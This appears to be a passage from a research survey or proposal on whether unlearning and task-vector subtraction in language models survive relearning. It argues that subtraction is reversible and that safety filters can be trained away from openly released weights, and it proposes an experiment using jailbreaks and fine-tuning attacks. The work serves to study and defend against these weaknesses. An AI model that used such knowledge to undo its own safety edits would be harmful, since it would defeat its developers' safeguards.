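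How much forgotten knowledge returns depends on the retraining data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few relevant examples restored it fully, and that biology examples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Irrelevant examples restored nothing. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data can bring back forgotten text it doesn't overlap with, and attributes this to syntax. The two results are compatible if the harmless data resembled the forgotten text in syntax.

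The amount of retraining data may matter too. NPO, the milder version of gradient ascent, resisted relearning best in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), where researchers retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten material. But in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), NPO models quickly recovered the material when retrained on all of it.

These experiments mostly test the removal of knowledge, and mostly use methods other than subtraction. Liu and colleagues concluded that plain subtraction does not remove all harmful knowledge, but they judged this from the model's answers and did not try retraining it. There is reason to expect that retraining would quickly reverse the subtraction. In the single-score model used earlier to explain gradient ascent, subtracting the change from a hundred steps of fine-tuning left the score at about −4.6. Retraining needs only six steps to bring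 it back above 0, because a model learns fastest from answers to which it assigns low probability. Safety fine-tuning that pushed the score equally low would be just as easy to undo.

The location of a change may matter more than its size. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that unlearning lasts longer when it is concentrated in weights that matter only for the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the main directions in a model's activations, which are also the easiest to recover. A harm vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning, so it probably shares this weakness. LoX used only the main directions of a weight change and still held up well, but those may not be the main directions of the activations.

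*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that most approximate unlearning methods produce a model that works differently inside from one retrained without the unwanted data. A subtracted model may therefore give the same answers as one that never learned the material but need much less training to relearn it.

Subtraction is also reversible in principle, since

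θ_new + λτ = θ

Apart from rounding, subtracting a task vector destroys no information. If a developer releases the edited weights openly, the edit protects against misuse only while nobody has the vector, the original weights or the means to retrain the model. Safety fine-tuning has much the same problem. Glass and colleagues note that anyone with unrestricted access to a model can remove its safety filters by training. Making an edit irreversible would not solve this, because refusals returned in their experiment even though ddᵀW had been removed from the matrices. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers does not face the same risk.

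### An experiment to compare the two methods

To settle how subtraction compares with safety fine-tuning, researchers would need to run all four tests on the same starting model with the same amount of data. They could collect 1,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtraction would use the harmful answers, supervised safety fine-tuning would use the refusals, and DPO would use both. Every method would get the same harmless examples and the same computing time, including the time spent searching for settings.

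The edited models should also start with the same attack success rate on direct requests. Otherwise, a stronger edit could look more durable just because it started with a lower rate. An unedited model and one with a random vector subtracted would serve as controls.

| Test | Procedure | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | Leave one category of harm out of the training data at a time | Harmful answers in the missing category |
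| Jailbreaks | Use a fixed set chosen before anyone edits the models | Harmful answers, refusals and broken text |
| Later fine-tuning | Train on instructions, code and mathematics, with and without a few harmful examples | Harmful answers at several stages, and the share of the edit reversed |
| Recovery | Teach the starting model invented facts, remove them, then retrain on some of them | Accuracy on the other facts, compared with a model that never learned them |

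Invented facts are a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also give a clear result when a model is retrained on some of the facts the edit was meant to remove. This retraining cannot teach the model the other, unrelated facts, so if those return, the edit had only hidden them.

With 500 requests per test and attack success rates near 10%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Cao and colleagues found that differences between training runs can be much larger, so each method would need several runs. Researchers should also report over-refusal and utility at every stage.
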